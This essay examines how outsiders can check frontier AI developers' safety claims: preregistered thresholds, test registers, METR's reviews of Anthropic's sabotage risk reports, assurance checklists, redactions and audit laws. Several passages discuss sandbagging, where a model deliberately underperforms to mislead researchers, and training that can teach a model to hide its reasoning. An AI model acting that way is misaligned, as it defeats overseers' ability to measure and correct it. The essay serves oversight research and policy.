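Clinical researchers name their primary endpoint before a trial. A developer could similarly give an outsider its threshold, test questions, elicitation methods and predicted score before testing a model. If the developer raised the threshold after seeing the score, the outsider would know.

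METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) recommended that Anthropic make more predictions about its models' performance, partly so that surprises would be noticed. The next spring, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks Claude Opus 4.6 could complete. Anthropic also had not said how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would suggest that the model had dangerous goals. Without such a standard, a developer can describe almost any amount of misbehaviour as reassuring.

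A staff survey at Anthropic shows how choices made after the answers come in can affect the result. The company relied mainly on this survey to conclude that Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. At first, two of the 16 participants thought the model already could, and three thought it probably could within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic questioned those five again and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

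METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that follow-up conversations may push people towards less worrying answers. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had read only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, following up only on worrying answers can distort the result. If four people misread a question and give answers that are too worrying, and another four misread it and give answers that are too reassuring, the company corrects only the first four mistakes and leaves the ones that make the model look safe.

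The answer options were also too coarse. The lowest, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50 percent, so Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 percent.

A plan fixed in advance could have set finer options and required follow-ups with everyone or no one. Such a plan would not stop a developer from choosing a lenient threshold, or from testing the model privately before writing the plan. It could also commit the developer to a bad test. The ISCHEMIA trial handled this problem by letting an independent panel change the endpoint, and an AI developer could give the same power to people who have not seen the model's scores.

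### Registering every test

Advance plans don't help if the developer can drop a test from its report. Suppose a developer tests a model for a dangerous capability with four different sets of tools, and the model scores 38, 44, 47 and 56 against a threshold of 50. The developer could publish only one of the first three scores and report a result below the threshold. If it had to register each run before starting, readers would know that results were missing. Singh and colleagues similarly asked Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently.

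A register would also show readers whether a developer ran a test, so the developer could no longer hide a poor score by leaving them unsure, as it can in Dye's model. The developer could still withhold the score on the grounds that publishing it would help rivals, as in Verrecchia's model.

Knowing that a test took place can be useful even when the score is unpublished, because outsiders can ask about it. Anthropic reported testing whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave so rarely that ordinary testing would miss it. The company gave no score because it thought it had elicited the model's ability too poorly for the result to mean much. When METR asked, Anthropic privately confirmed that the score was low.

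Unlike a register, a reporting checklist doesn't reveal unreported tests, though it improves the description of reported ones. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares three model reports with one such checklist, STREAM, which lists the details outsiders need to judge chemical and biological tests.

A developer could still avoid an unwelcome result by never running the test. It could also run the test informally first and register it only once it knew what to expect. Developers test models throughout training, so a register of every run would be enormous, while one limited to official tests would miss the informal runs. An auditor might find those runs in the developer's computing records.

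### Forecasts from someone else

A developer's remarks can't lower a forecast if the evaluator calculates it from past results instead of relying on those remarks. But the evaluator may still need the developer's data. For its 2025 review, METR asked how much Anthropic had increased effective compute between models, meaning the computing power needed to reach the same performance with unchanged methods. Anthropic supplied estimates and compared Opus 4's final score on a coding benchmark with what early training had suggested. METR could not directly verify the compute estimates.

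Independence can also make forecasts less accurate, as it may have done for analysts who stopped receiving private hints. An evaluator can limit this problem by making one forecast from public data and another after seeing confidential material, then publishing both. Readers could then see how much the developer's information changed the forecast. Models the developer had withheld would still distort the public forecast.

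### Checking a developer's answers

Outside reviewers can examine evidence that a developer won't publish, but they depend on the developer to provide it. METR's assurance checklist, which it first used with OpenAI for GPT-5, lists statements that the developer confirms or declines to confirm, with a short explanation. METR used a similar list in its 2025 review of whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work.

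Several of the statements deal with sandbagging. One is that the developer has not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability. Another is that nobody has seen the model deliberately underperform at any stage of training, despite monitoring that should have detected it. A third is that METR's access is enough to match the best performance seen inside the company. Anthropic had argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because the company would then use it less. METR disagreed because a model might have reason to mislead researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a better opportunity.

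With such a checklist, a developer that wanted to mislead a reviewer would have to give a false answer instead of just leaving something out. METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers, and also asked to interview employees who had not yet seen them. METR had managed only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

Anthropic did have to correct one answer, which had indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The mistake looks honest, since Anthropic found the contrary evidence itself, but METR would have missed it if it had accepted the checklist without further questions.

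METR was unable to publish Anthropic's answers, and Lucas Sato of METR said the GPT-5 report had also left out details of OpenAI's checklist. He added that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

### Reviewing the redactions and the first draft

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the passages Anthropic had removed from its 2025 report. METR considered what kind of material was missing, whether Anthropic's reasons for removing it were sound, whether secrecy was worth the loss to the public, and whether the material affected METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified. METR also accepted all five redactions in the report on Opus 4.6, but thought Anthropic should have cited operational security, in addition to public safety, as a reason for one of them.

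This makes it harder for a developer to pass off an embarrassing fact as a trade secret. But a reviewer who reports that evidence is missing may not be able to supply it, and a review of redactions doesn't cover facts that were never in the document. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR did not judge whether Anthropic should have published the information it had shared privately with METR, although some of that information had led METR to drop objections.

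A reviewer's comments can also improve a report before the public sees the review, which can hide how weak the first draft was. METR (2026) published reviews of both the original and the revised Opus 4.6 report, and recommended that people read the review of the original. METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones from the review of the revised version.

METR did the same in May 2026 for the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. In the original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. The updated review assumes that Anthropic will correct this and finds no fault with Anthropic's presentation of the evidence. Someone who read only the updated review would learn of the mistake only from a footnote or an appendix. Keeping both versions, like keeping an analyst's opening forecast, shows what changed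 before the final result.

### What developers ask for in return

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of both of these reviews of its 2026 reports. It did not, but METR wants future agreements to let developers remove only sensitive information. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, and none of them had the right to approve the final report. However, until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could leave without METR revealing its departure. If six companies joined such a study and two left because they disliked the preliminary findings, the public would see four participants and have no reason to suspect that there had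 been more.

METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies had affected the study. Partly for that reason, it offered the silent exit. It was also fairly reluctant to contest redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. Disclosing this helps readers judge the report, but a developer that behaves badly might still look better than it should.

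According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free access to their models. A developer therefore can't threaten to cut METR's fee, but it can refuse access for the next evaluation. The SEC worried about similar pressure on analysts who depended on companies for information.

### Who writes the threshold and who hires the auditor

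Some American states now require part of this openness. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Publication makes a loosened threshold easier to notice, but developers still write the thresholds themselves, and neither the publishing duty nor the reporting duty gives an outsider the job of choosing an auditor.

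Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much the audits restrain developers will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, and on whether the auditors may question a developer's thresholds. If they check only whether a developer followed its own framework, a developer with a lenient threshold can pass.

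The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until a month later. Because the companies hire their own auditors, they can favour those they expect to be lenient.

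The federal government has a separate, confidential framework for reviewing frontier models. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish it. If the framework contains danger thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has changed them or whether developers helped write them.

Listed companies also pay their own auditors. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act reduced this conflict of interest by creating an oversight board and limiting the consulting that auditors could do for the companies they audit. It also made audit firms rotate the partner in charge. For AI, a public body could go further by assigning auditors, paying them from a fee charged to all developers, and letting them challenge the thresholds. A developer would have less power over its auditor, but it could still play down an upcoming model in public, as companies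 could still lower forecasts after Regulation FD.
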